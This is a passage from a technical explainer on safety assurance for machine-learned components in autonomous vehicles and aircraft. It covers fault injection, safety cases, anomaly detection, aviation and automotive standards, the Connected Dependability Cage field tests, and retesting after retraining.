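Fault injection is much faster than ordinary taxiing because testers don't have to wait for faults to occur. Suppose maintenance records show that steering actuators weaken once every 1,000 hours. If the system handles 300 randomly chosen actuator faults without an accident, the upper bound on accidents is 1% per fault, or one per 100,000 hours from this cause. Establishing the same bound through ordinary taxiing would take 300,000 hours without an accident.

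The shorter route also depends on the maintenance records giving the right fault rate and on the injected faults resembling real ones. Each kind of fault needs its own trials, and the trials give no bound for a fault that nobody listed.

### Where detection enters a safety case

No practical number of trials can establish a very low accident rate, so engineers combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, which supports each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. The National Academies report gives UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example of this approach. Hodge and colleagues describe how teams derive requirements for each learned component from the safety requirements for the whole system.

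The rate-of-harm formula can do this for the taxiing aircraft. Suppose its builders allow one accident per 100,000 hours from weak actuators, which occur once every 1,000 hours, and the controller can tolerate only half of them. The rescue may then fail in at most 2% of the cases the controller can't tolerate. If the brakes account for 1%, the detector may miss or be late for another 1%. With the 5-degree heading error used earlier, an alarm is late if it comes more than about 1.4 seconds after the fault. The detector must therefore raise an alarm within that time in at least 99% of the faults that the controller can't tolerate, and 300 trials without a missed or late alarm could support this requirement.

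Hodge and colleagues ask for measurable requirements like this instead of "a robust OOD detector". Their example, a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, is easier to test but leaves out the delay.

An anomaly detector supports the safety case in several ways. During development, it can find parts of the operational design domain that the training data barely cover, and the team can include the number of such gaps in its release criteria. In operation, the team can use alarms and logs to check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. The detector also supports claims about the finished system, such as that the aircraft will stop safely if snow begins to fall.

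That claim about snow needs evidence that the detector recognises snow, that its alarm comes in time and that the brakes work on a slippery surface. Hodge and colleagues cite Ramakrishna's warning that the usual templates for safety cases don't show how confidence in a learned component affects confidence in the whole system.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from known novelties to unknown ones. The National Academies report recommends holding out some kinds of novelty, training the detector on increasing numbers of the others and extrapolating its error rate. The estimate is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. Independent teams can at least draw up separate lists of what might go wrong. If one team's list contains several serious conditions that the other's lacks, both lists are probably incomplete.

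Methods for testing integrated systems are also less mature than methods for testing models. The National Academies report finds little guidance in research or standards on evaluating learned components once they are part of a working system.

### Guidance from regulators and standards bodies

In aviation, testing alone isn't enough to argue that a system is safe. Valentin and colleagues cite DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which states that testing cannot show the absence of errors. Regulators are developing "learning assurance" for learned components, meaning evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model.

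EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It opened the proposal for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that this first proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. An aircraft that taxied with no pilot involved would probably fall outside both levels.

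Valentin and colleagues list several of the monitoring objectives in EASA's earlier guidance as "anticipated", which suggests they are not yet firm requirements. These include the objectives for a model's inputs and outputs and one of those for its internal representation. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a joint report on neural networks in aviation, treats out-of-distribution detection as part of the safety assessment.

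*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA's guidance sets high-level objectives but gives only limited help with turning assumptions about operation into evidence about a neural network. For the taxiing aircraft, developers must largely work out for themselves how to get from "clear days" to a specific set of images and a tested detector.

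For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, including hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unfamiliar scene. Aslam and colleagues object that both standards assume complete, well-defined requirements, which nobody can write for a network that learns to recognize pedestrians from examples.

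ISO/PAS 8800 specifically covers AI in road vehicles. ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance for aircraft, in which monitors and a trusted fallback limit what an unverified function can do, much as in the Simplex architecture. Standards bodies revise these documents, so a team should take its exact monitoring requirements from the current editions.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam and colleagues designed the Connected Dependability Cage to combine monitoring, a fallback and retraining in an automated car. It has two monitors:

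- The function monitor compares the objects reported by several perception models, such as one that uses a camera and one that uses lidar (laser distance measurements). It considers only objects in a safety zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one model disagrees with the majority, the system stops using its output.
- The anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the system is meant to switch to a path without AI, which groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

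When either monitor raises an alarm, the car also records the scene for later training. Human operators can watch the car remotely and intervene if it can't resolve a problem itself.

The team tested each monitor separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In the first test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model detected a truck, the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because two models that disagree can't form a majority.

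In the second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

These tests show that the monitors can work on a real car, but they don't measure a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Aslam and colleagues also state that they haven't yet validated the automatic switch to the path without AI. That path may also fail to recognize the same person, since someone lying down might not fit the shape rule for pedestrians. If so, the alarm would trigger a switch to a fallback that fails on the same scene.

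The second run repeated the scenario that supplied the new training data, so the retraining result also doesn't show whether the model would recognise another person lying in a different position at night. Once the alarm is gone, the car has to rely on its ordinary perception and planning to avoid the person, and the test didn't measure how reliable those are.

### Retesting after retraining

The National Academies report treats this cycle of detection, data collection and retraining as essential for systems that will keep encountering new situations. But each round changes the system that the team tested, and the report warns that small changes to data, model parameters or configuration can have very large effects on behaviour.

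A threshold that suited the old model may be badly wrong for the retrained one. Suppose a detector uses the learned controller's own features, its normal scores follow a bell curve around zero, and the threshold is 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. That gives a false alarm about every 95 minutes. If retraining widens the spread of the scores by 20%, the same threshold is only 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and false alarms come about every five minutes. Operators would notice that quickly. If retraining instead shrank all the scores by 20%, false alarms would almost disappear, but the detector would miss anomalies that it used to catch, and the team might mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

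Even a detector with separate, fixed features needs another test if the builders add to its record of normal images. As in the earlier example, adding images of drizzle can make it miss more heavy rain. Retraining the controller also changes which images it gets wrong, so the controller and an unchanged detector can fail on the same image more or less often than before.

The recorded scenes include only what the old detector flagged, so training on them doesn't help with the dangerous scenes it missed. The team should also look for those missed scenes, for example by reviewing every hard correction by a pilot. Once a scene is in the training data, the team can no longer use it to test how the system handles novelty, so they should put some of the flagged scenes straight into a test set that nobody trains on.

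How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change to the taxiing aircraft | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Controller retrained on new images | Calibration of any detector that uses its features, false-alarm tests, closed-loop tests with camera and actuator faults |
| New images added to the detector's record of normal | Threshold, false-alarm tests, detection and delay for each kind of camera anomaly |
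| New steering actuator | Plant model, CUSUM settings, actuator fault tests |
| New brakes or tyres | Stopping distances, time budget, fallback tests |
| Operation extended to another airfield or season | Operational design domain, hazard list, calibration data, field trials |

The 300 clean trials were on the old version, so they don't establish the 1% bound for the new one. The team can rerun the simulated trials overnight, which is a good reason to automate them, but the field trials take longer. Hodge and colleagues point out that an alarm in operation may lead to changes in the model, the detector and the safety case. A team that wants to retrain every week therefore has to be able to retest and update its safety case every week.
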